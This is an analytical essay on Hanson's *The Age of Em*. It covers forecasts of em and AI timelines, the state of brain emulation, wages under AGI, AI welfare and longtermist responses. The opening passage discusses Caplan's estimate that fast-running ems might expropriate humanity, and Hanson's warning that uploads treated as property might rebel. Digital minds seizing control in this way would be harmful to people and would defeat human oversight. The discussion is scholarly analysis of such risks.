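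Caplan answers with arithmetic. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he says, the chance in one human year would be around 40 percent, because ems live through so many generations in that time. The figure requires about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39 percent. Caplan doesn't say how long a generation is, and the answer depends heavily on it. For ems who live through a thousand years in each calendar year, the risk is:

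| Length of an em generation | Risk in one human year | Risk in two human years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years | 5% | 10% |

Ten years is short even for humans, and Hanson expects many ems to stay productive for a century or more, so the lower rows seem closer to his scenario. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and the risk may not be constant. It might fall if property rights that had lasted for centuries became harder to overturn, or rise if the ties between ems and humans faded until few ems cared. Even so, Caplan is right that a level of safety acceptable to a human society could be far too low at em speeds.

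Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could offer few guarantees. Caplan complained that this didn't address his calculation, and asked what was wrong with it.

Caplan doesn't expect the expropriation himself, because he thinks ems selected for docility would never rebel. Hanson, however, warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property, like taxing them heavily, could lead them to rebel. If he is right, humans who hope to live on their investments have a selfish reason to want the ems to be free.

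## What is left of the forecast now that AI has come before brain emulation?

Ems can earn a living only while nothing cheaper does their jobs. In his chapter summaries, Hanson therefore assumes that when the first ems arrive, other artificial intelligence will be "less than halfway to human level abilities", which leaves a long period when em labor is in high demand.

That assumption now looks wrong. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved major open problems in mathematics. AI can't yet do every job, but it seems at least halfway there. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's.

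By Hanson's own account, whether ems or AI came first matters more than the date. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post defending the book, he says that his guess of roughly a century "isn't central", and that ems could take many centuries as long as they came before human-level AI built by the usual methods.

### Where the centuries came from

In 2012 Hanson, a former AI researcher, went to a conference on probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences, 27 percent of which human judges rated true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that his old field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

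Hanson kept asking experts about their own specialties until 2017. Their answers ranged from less than 1 percent for robotic grasping to 20 percent for processing language. In constraint satisfaction, a kind of puzzle-solving, machines had passed humans long before. From July 2015 on, all three experts who commented on the pace of progress said it had recently picked up.

The method is very sensitive to who answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to Hanson's 15 or so experts and to 107 machine learning researchers who answered a similar question in 2016:

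| Who answered | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| All 107 researchers | 36 |
| The eight with at least 20 years in their field | 142 |
| The 69 with less than 10 years | 24 |

Hanson suggested that his figure was higher because he had asked only people with 20 years' experience, and this seems to explain part of the gap. But he guessed that emulation would take a century, which is in the middle of this range, so the method couldn't show which technology would come first.

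Extrapolating in a straight line is also risky if ability compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some ability doubles every four years and after 20 years is 5 percent of the way to human ability. A straight line predicts that the rest will take another 380 years, but with continued doubling it would take about 17. The arithmetic also treats each specialty as advancing separately, whereas language models improved translation, question answering and programming together.

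In his *Book Review*, Alexander complained at the time that Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, in favor of informal conversations. Yet as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. Hanson had also argued that more funding would bring little extra progress, citing a paper on government spending and crop yields. Alexander thought this was weak evidence about AI, where much of the money would be private.

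Alexander added that engineers usually build something new before they can copy the biological version. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. AI could already beat chess grandmasters, while upload researchers were "still struggling to make a worm that will wriggle".

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the likelihood of ems coming first was a side topic, and that he had less expertise on it than on what would follow if they did. That is consistent with a conditional forecast. Much of his analysis could still be right about a world that got ems first, though Alexander was right that AI would come before ems.

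### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behavior, from a simulation, which only has to match the behavior. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

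Brain mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so at $100 each a map would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall toward $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map to around $100 billion.

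Mapping even a mouse brain is still expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, for mapping all 70 million of its neurons. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 to $21 billion. AI is likely to reduce the cost of correction much more than the cost of imaging.

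A wiring diagram doesn't show how the neurons behave, and recording their activity is harder than mapping them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (November 2025) announced a supercomputer model of the mouse cortex for use in virtual experiments. But there is still no wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain, so nobody can yet copy a particular mouse.

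Learning may be the biggest obstacle to creating em workers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, reports that the leading worm model can move like a worm but cannot learn, because its connection strengths are fixed. The memo suggests that a human emulation with this limitation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Even Hanson's spurs typically have to last an hour, and his longer-lived ems build careers on decades of experience.

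The memo also estimates that running one human brain at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips (H100s), mostly because of the memory needed to store the state of its synapses. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, an em that needed 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, more than almost any human lawyer. The memo uses a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, which is enough for 2,000 such ems. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster, at a thousand times the cost, so the same stock could support two.

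These figures are rough, and better hardware would improve them greatly, but it also makes AI cheaper. An em would have to beat AI at the same job on the same chips while using much of its computing to imitate synapses.

The memo predicts that human-level AI will arrive before emulation, and that even superintelligent AI would probably need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce a human emulation, because slicing, staining and imaging a physical brain takes time. Ems may therefore appear after AI and with its help. People might want them as a way to survive death, or as a check on what humans value, but an economy with cheap AI would have little need for their labor.

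### Hanson's dates since the book

Hanson still presents the scenario. In 2026 he gave a talk under the book's title in Puerto Rico for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies.

If anything, his timing has become looser than the book's estimate of roughly a century. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he says that if past trends continue, the economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. AI hasn't yet brought growth anywhere near that speed, so unlike his assumption that brain emulation would come first, his growth forecast has not failed.

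Hanson had also argued that the em era would be long enough to matter even though ems would speed up AI research. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he supposes that ems arrive halfway to human-level AI, with ten doublings of the economy still to go. If the economy doubles every month, that takes ten months, but ems running fast enough would experience it as at least ten centuries. He rejects the idea that a million brilliant ems at a million times human speed could finish the work in a fraction of a second. They would cost as much as a trillion ems at human speed, and he says the rate of progress in some fields rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster.

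A commenter under the post says it "has aged badly". That is fair criticism of the premise that ordinary AI was two to four centuries away. The argument about diminishing returns could still be right, and it now applies to AI systems that do AI research.

### What carries over to AI workers

Hanson's argument about copying fits AI better than it fits ems. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has computers for, and spread the cost of training over all of them. Nobody has to find a lawyer willing to be copied, wait for selection to favor people who accept lower wages, or collect debts from the copies. An agent that a user starts for one task and then shuts down does the work of a spur, and Hanson's arithmetic about hardware costs applies to it almost unchanged.

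Prices still depend on competition. A company with the only model capable of some job can charge far more than the model costs to run, just as a single clan could. If several companies offer equally good models, the price should fall toward the cost of computing.

Much of what Hanson says about ems as people doesn't carry over to AI. An em clan pools its own money, whereas a company owns the copies of its AI model, collects what they earn and is responsible for what they do. There is also little reason to expect AI agents to retire, marry or become religious just because productive humans tend to.

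Caplan suggested in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) that these details would matter little even if ems came first. He wrote that the difference between ems and general AI would be "modest", because employers would copy the most robot-like humans. He called talk of ems' love lives and religiosity silly.

The two men then tested how much of the book depends on this. Caplan checked 23 quotations from random pages on economics, organization and sociology, and concluded that Hanson was 80 percent wrong, down from his earlier estimate of at least 90 percent. Hanson set aside four quotations, mostly as misreadings or points Caplan couldn't judge, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19. Six of the 12 arose because Caplan thought ems would have no real personality or preferences of their own. The sample is tiny and Hanson did the recount, but the count suggests that roughly a third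 of the claims in those chapters require workers with human minds.

Caplan's conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. Companies trained software directly instead of searching for docile people to scan. Because they trained it partly on human writing, its manners are more human than "robot-like" suggests. Alexander came closer when he predicted AI that would be "totally inhuman". He compared Hanson's book to *Star Wars*, where ships can cross a galaxy but still have human pilots, because stories need characters like us.

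Hanson's assumption that nobody can usefully redesign a mind fails for AI too. Developers don't fully understand their models, but they can retrain them, combine them with other software and change how they tend to behave. In the em scenario, ignorance about the brain delays the outcomes that Bostrom and Alexander fear. There is no such delay with AI, and an economy run by it could start near the far end of Alexander's spectrum without first wearing down any human minds.

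### Wages when software can do any job

The wage argument does not depend on machines having human minds. In a post for Econlib (2011), Caplan reports that he and Hanson almost completely agreed that intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots, while humans lived well on what they owned. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations become richer. One commenter pointed out that robots might subsist on much less than humans, so wages could fall below what a human needs to survive.

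Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works this out for the research group Epoch AI. He assumes software that can replace humans in every task, including physical work and any jobs that people invent later. His model is a standard one:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

The letters mean what they did in Hanson's growth model, except that K is now all capital. L again covers both human and machine labor. W is land, which stands for anything scarce that investment can't produce. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, so more labor lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it.

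Suppose, to add some invented numbers, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1:

| Change | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| A thousand times as much labor | 6% |
| A thousand times as much labor and capital | 50% |
| The same, with technology twice as productive | 100% |

The first row describes what Barnett fears in the short term. AI workers multiply as fast as factories can make chips, while railroads and power plants take years to build. But AI could help build those things and invent better ones, so he thinks wages might hold up or rise for many years. In the main case of Hanson's growth model, however, wages fall with the price of computers as soon as machines can do human jobs.

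Barnett expects technology to reach physical limits in the long run. Even at 1 percent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, land and energy limit production, and each additional AI worker lowers the wage. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at the cost of keeping a human alive, but with AI they fall to the cost of the energy an AI needs, which could be much lower.

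Many economists argue that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something. Barnett agrees but says this guarantees them a job, not a living wage. If software can do all of a person's work for ten cents an hour, that person can still find a job at that rate.

He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses informed by the model, which includes no dates. The claim that wages will fall is sounder, provided that AI can do everything. If customers still insist on a human for some services, wages for those services could rise with output, as they do in one version of Hanson's own model.

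AI could also surpass human ability before a labor market in which humans compete with copies of about their own ability has fully formed. In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander says he expects superhuman AI before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy.

Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, public benefits or charity. Hanson's humans could do the same, but he expects wages to make up a growing share of world income because ems are paid workers. If AI does the same work at the same price, that money goes to whoever owns the AI instead.

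### Whether AI systems have welfare

Hanson's case for a good future depends on workers whose lives matter morally. He could defend this for ems by pointing to their similarity to humans. If an emulation works for the same internal reasons as a human brain, anyone who thinks it feels nothing has to explain what it lacks. Today's AI can produce human-sounding answers by quite different means, so those answers are much weaker evidence that it feels anything.

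If AI systems have no welfare, trillions of them add nothing to the utilitarian total. The total is then just the welfare of humans, which depends on how widely they share the proceeds. Caplan would be content with that, since he wrote in 2011 that robots without mental states could no more consume wages than his toaster could eat bread, and that humanity would then have "an extremely bright future". If the humans disappeared too, the economy would benefit no one, and Bostrom compares such an economy to a Disneyland with no children.

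If AI systems have welfare, their numbers could matter as much as Hanson thought, but his reasons for expecting good lives no longer apply. He could assume that ems would enjoy friendship, beautiful surroundings and a job well done because humans do. Nobody knows what would make an AI's existence go well, or whether to count each model, each copy or each conversation as a separate life. Asking the systems is little help, since a developer can train a model to report that it is content.

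The argument about pay does not depend on whether an AI program feels anything. An employer choosing between a person and a program compares what they cost and what they produce, so a program without feelings can still undercut the person.

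## How longtermist writers use the scenario

Longtermist writers mostly take Hanson's account of what happens once minds are cheap to copy, then ask what laws such a world would need and whether it would be worth having. They mostly don't use the em economy to predict who will do the work. Some critics suspect that these writers want such a future. To check, one can ask each writer how likely Hanson's economy is, whether it would be good, what should change, and whether its market order is a choice.

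### Hardly anyone forecasts it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws on Hanson more openly than most longtermist writers. He says *The Age of Em* inspired much of his *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), part of a series arguing that this century could be the most important ever. He borrows Hanson's ideas of minds that run fast, temporary copies that retire to a slow life, and teams that adjust their speeds so that every part of a project finishes on time.

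But he finds the book "overly specific" in many places, and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. He gives no probability for Hanson's economy. He makes the looser claim that any technology that let people copy minds and control their surroundings completely would transform the world, and he uses uploading because it is the easiest example to picture. He also expects advanced AI to come before uploading and speed up research on it.

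Citing Hanson's growth paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom say in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that wages could fall to machine subsistence if copying goes far enough. Their claim doesn't require ems to come first.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill makes less use of the scenario in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The book's online *End Notes* cite *The Age of Em* alongside two technical works on brain emulation, and cite Hanson separately on the history of growth. The book presents uploading as one of several ways people might make their values last. MacAskill has since moved further from ems, telling 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he now works on "AGI preparedness", which means taking seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within a few years.

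### Good compared with what?

Karnofsky thinks a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, and that its first years might determine which. Digital people would never have to suffer disease, hunger or violence. But whoever controls their virtual surroundings could have almost unlimited power over them. To stay in power, a ruler could program a server to return everyone on it to an earlier state whenever somebody else was about to take over.

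Shulman and Bostrom are more enthusiastic about digital minds than Hanson is, but their reasons make his economy look inferior to other futures with such minds. Hanson's ems keep human minds, and evolution has limited human happiness. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mate offers a comparable gain. Pain may therefore have evolved to be more intense than pleasure. Engineers who designed minds from scratch could correct this and might produce far more welfare from the same hardware. A total utilitarian who accepted this argument would have little reason to aim for Hanson's economy, even if every em in it had a life worth living.

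Shulman and Bostrom also take a darker view of spurs than Hanson, who compares the end of a spur to forgetting. They think there could be enormous numbers of short lives and deaths, as owners erase outdated minds and give the hardware to more profitable ones. If it is bad to die young when one could have lived long, such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives. Shulman and Bostrom concede that an exact copy may not be a new person, in which case Hanson's comparison could be right.

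In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as one of the three main kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilization. An entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' main discussion site, defines a dystopia as a civilization "devoid of most value" and sets out Ord's three types. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all people want a desired one.

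The em economy could fall into more than one of Ord's types. If every em wanted limits on copying but none could arrange them, it might be of the undesired type. Hanson expects most ems to be glad to exist, so if their world were bad, it would more likely be of the desired type. Whether it would be bad depends on the moral theory. The EA Forum entry points out that for a classical utilitarian, even a world where everyone lives as well as today's most privileged people falls enormously short of one designed for good experiences.

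In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom starts from the much happier premise that people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well, then asks what would give life meaning. Because he assumes good government, his utopia differs from the lightly regulated economy that Hanson assumes.

### Rules for worlds of copies

These writers differ most from Hanson in how much attention they give to law. In the companion *Digital People FAQ* on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky sketches a fairly optimistic world in which digital people have full legal rights from the start. Nobody under 18 may be copied, and the owner of a server can't change people's surroundings without their consent. Each new digital person must start with a server contract prepaid until perhaps a hundred years after the birth of the person copied. He contrasts this with a rule that whoever owns a server can run anything on it,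 which would let people copy anyone, experiment on the copies and force them to work.

How much the prepaid contract would change Hanson's economy depends on how fast the copy must run, which Karnofsky doesn't specify. Suppose a 40-year-old makes a copy for an eight-hour job, so the law requires paying for 60 years of server time in advance. At human speed, those years take about 66,000 times as much computing as the job, and hardly anyone would make spurs. At a thousandth of human speed, they take 66 times as much. At a millionth, the slowest speed Hanson considers, they take only about 7 percent as much, and the retired copy experiences roughly half an hour in 60 years. A legislature that wanted to protect spurs would have to regulate speed as well as lifespan.

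The contract also would not prevent low wages. People could keep making copies as long as somebody could pay for the server time, so wages would fall to the cost of the guaranteed life instead of the cost of the job.

To examine the copying of digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or requiring would-be parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. People who copied themselves might have to share one vote among all the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that laws acceptable for humans with these powers may also be acceptable for digital minds. Without such laws, even a basic income would fail to support humans, because each payment would have to shrink as the population grew, until it was enough only for a digital mind.

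Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise between humans and the digital minds that could benefit most from resources. If those minds received 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be extremely rich. This is plausible on Hanson's figures, because an economy that doubled every month would be 10,000 times its present size after a little over 13 months, and 0.01 percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. Keeping the agreement would be harder once humans are a tiny and slow minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, then ask whether it is wrong to design people so that they will consent.

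Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, go further towards regulation. They thank Hanson for comments and cite his book, but warn that the results of unregulated evolution "may not be good" and would override the values of governments and voters. They want laws against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives. They also doubt that consent is reliable protection when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Hanson expects selection to do something very close to this with the most accommodating workers, though he wouldn't call it exploitation.

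Hanson doubted that any government could watch every computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to private hardware, who would report any crime and then discard all memory of the visit. They cite Hanson's own book for this way of regulating the economy he describes. They mention minimum wages among the laws that might apply inside computers. They offer all of this tentatively and say they aren't ready to endorse the propositions officially.

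MacAskill also rejects leaving the future to competition. Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes him as writing that "an entirely laissez-faire approach would not be possible" for anyone who wants to avoid permanently bad values. He suggests, among other measures, an international rule to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a firm from dominating a market. An em nation could multiply its population in an afternoon by copying its members, so such a rule would in effect limit copying.

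His main historical case is slavery, which he thinks could easily have survived. According to the *End Notes*, he thinks it more likely than not that if history ran a hundred times, between ten and ninety of the runs would still have at least 1 percent of people enslaved at today's level of technology. Nobody can test this judgment, but the evidence on British abolition is more solid. British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the first four years after emancipation than in the last four years before it, and taxpayers gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation. Britain also used threats and bribes to get other countries to act against the slave trade. So a rich state did once give up a profitable labor system and press its rivals to follow, though it had the world's strongest navy and decades in which to do it.

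| Writer | How likely is Hanson's economy? | Would it be good? | What should people do? | Is the market order a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Analysis useful in at least 10 percent of futures | Probably, on balance | Speed up research on brain cells; avoid strong central control | In principle, but he doubts that anyone can change it much |
| Karnofsky | No figure; expects little resemblance | Digital people could be very good or very bad | Secure legal rights first, then be patient | Yes, mainly through rights against server owners |
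| *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* | No figure; low wages are a possibility | Great potential, with serious danger for humans | Agree in advance to share resources | Yes, including limits on reproduction |
| Bostrom and Shulman | No figure | Unregulated competition may turn out badly | Regulate the creation of minds | Yes, possibly including wage laws |
| MacAskill | Uploading is one possibility among several | Competition may select bad values | Keep options open and limit domination | Yes |

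### Is Hanson a longtermist?

Hanson is mostly a longtermist by the usual definition. In his review, he agrees with most of MacAskill's book and accepts that the future might be very big, that this matters, and that people should do a lot to prevent extinction, collapse or stagnation. He also mentions that MacAskill suggested the title *The Age of Em* to him.

Hanson's institutional ties are weak evidence of who shares his views. When his book came out, the Future of Humanity Institute congratulated him as its research associate and reprinted the summary from the book's website, but offered no judgment of its own.

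Hanson first wrote his grant proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, for the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In it, he said that no person or organization had intentionally funded his work on ems, which he had done in his own time as a tenured professor. The new project was about AI that develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single actor in control. He promised mainly to predict what would happen rather than recommend what to do.

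Open Philanthropy, a major effective altruist funder, gave a grant in June 2016 for Hanson to analyze a scenario in which AI is assembled from accumulated software tools. A later top-up brought the total to $277,435. *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) calls Hanson's em book thoughtful but says that Open Philanthropy does not agree with all its claims. The funder also did not think the new scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and worried that advanced AI might be very different from other software. That worry was sensible, since developers now train general models instead of assembling them from accumulated tools. Nothing in the documents suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted to bring about the future it paid Hanson to analyze.

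Hanson disagrees with many longtermists about who should control how values change. MacAskill fears "value lock-in", a point after which the values that guide the world stop changing. In the review, Hanson objects that the term covers two different processes. A single power might take over and freeze its values, or long competition might settle on whichever values survive best. He considers the first much more dangerous, and thinks that any authority strong enough to limit competition makes it more likely.

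Hanson also doubts that immortal minds would have fixed values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and so does software that nobody deletes. This is a good reply to the claim that immortality is enough to fix values. It is a weaker reply to Karnofsky, whose imagined ruler resets people when they change their minds and so doesn't need their values to stay fixed. But such a ruler needs control of the servers, which supports Hanson's fear of central power.

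### Hanson and Grace on changing values

The clearest statement of this disagreement is a recorded conversation between Hanson and Katja Grace, an AI researcher who also ran the reading group on *Superintelligence*. They were discussing AI, but most of what they said also applies to ems. The game designer Frank Lantz briefly paraphrases the conversation in *Tales from the Drift Wars*.

Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the future went to beings whose values produced nothing she considers good. Hanson answers that human values about family, religion, work and much else have already changed enormously, and would keep changing without AI. Grace suggests that these changes affected people's means more than their deepest ends, such as happiness. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that nobody really knows which of their own values are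 the deep ones.

Grace then describes a world in which nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows, with nobody there to enjoy it. She is sure this would leave out what she cares about, even if she can't say exactly what that is. Hanson thinks conscious experience might be cheap to add to AI, and that customers who cared about it would pay for it. Grace doubts this and suggests that people might prefer a cook or a chauffeur who felt nothing.

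Hanson also asks where one should stop accepting losses. Someone might accept losing a favorite song if hip hop survived, then losing hip hop if music survived, then losing music if people still enjoyed something complex and skillful. He sees no principle for choosing among these levels. Grace says that people have reason to preserve whatever they do value.

Her argument is stronger here. People can recognize an outcome that is far past every plausible stopping point without knowing exactly where to stop, and the ledger seems to be such an outcome. Hanson is more persuasive about ordinary change, where each generation has disliked things that the next found normal.

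When Grace asks what he thinks, Hanson says he fears a civilization that coordinates worldwide to prevent strange changes, never leaves the solar system and slowly decays. His example of such prevention is nuclear energy, which he thinks people have held back to their great loss. He says that once colonists leave for another star, nobody will be able to control their descendants. He still prefers expansion, even though those descendants would be very weird by present standards.

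Grace asks about merely delaying change to gain more influence over it. Hanson doubts that a delay would make much difference in the long run, and compares the attempt to engineers in 1960 trying to decide what all future computers could be like. Grace points out that those engineers built the computers they wanted. The comparison is also limited for ems because people could stop using a bad computer but might be unable to shut down a bad economy of fast minds.

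Hanson cares about how values change. His page at George Mason University lists recent work on the worldwide fall in fertility and on "cultural drift", which he considers its underlying cause. He seems to trust changes that competition tests and worry about the rest. Grace, like Bostrom in 2004 and 2014, worries about what competition would select.

### Are such futures the movement's ideal?

Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Hanson has links to more of these movements than most people do, through *Extropy*, the Oxford institute and a blog that many rationalists read.

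Torres argues that longtermists regard the "nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people" as a worse tragedy than the deaths of everyone now alive, and that this view makes it easy to justify harming present people. Hanson's ratings are stronger evidence for that charge than much of what critics cite, because he rates the future as only slightly less valuable if biological humans go extinct but ems survive.

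Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label treats very different thinkers as one group. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Brennan grants that the label picks out premises the two share, for instance that human minds aren't unique and that their descendants can spread across the stars, but sharing those premises doesn't mean wanting the same future. A medieval peasant would notice similar agreement between Republicans and Democrats about voting and free speech.

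Brennan's essay doesn't mention Hanson, but one of its examples is directly relevant to his views. Brennan says that some people who worry about AI still reject the idea that a universe with more, worse-off people can be better than one with fewer, better-off people. Hanson accepts that idea, and it is one of the main reasons for valuing an economy of trillions of low-paid workers. A longtermist who rejects it can care just as much about the distant future yet see little to like in the em economy.

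The essay is less convincing on Torres's own views. Brennan argues that Torres wants to end technological progress, which would harm sick and disabled people. Even if that is right, it doesn't show what longtermists want. Brennan also says that the disagreement over whether to put AI or climate change first is about facts, and that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That may be true of AI risk, but the dispute between Hanson and Hughes over possible people showed that philosophy does matter to disagreements about ems.

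The texts in the table support a narrower charge than the one Torres makes. None of the other writers presents Hanson's lightly regulated economy as an ideal, and all of them want rules that he considers unlikely or dangerous. But some want a future with a great many digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman say that superintelligent ones "should be brought into existence and be allowed to thrive". People who object to that goal would still disagree with them even if ems had better labor laws.
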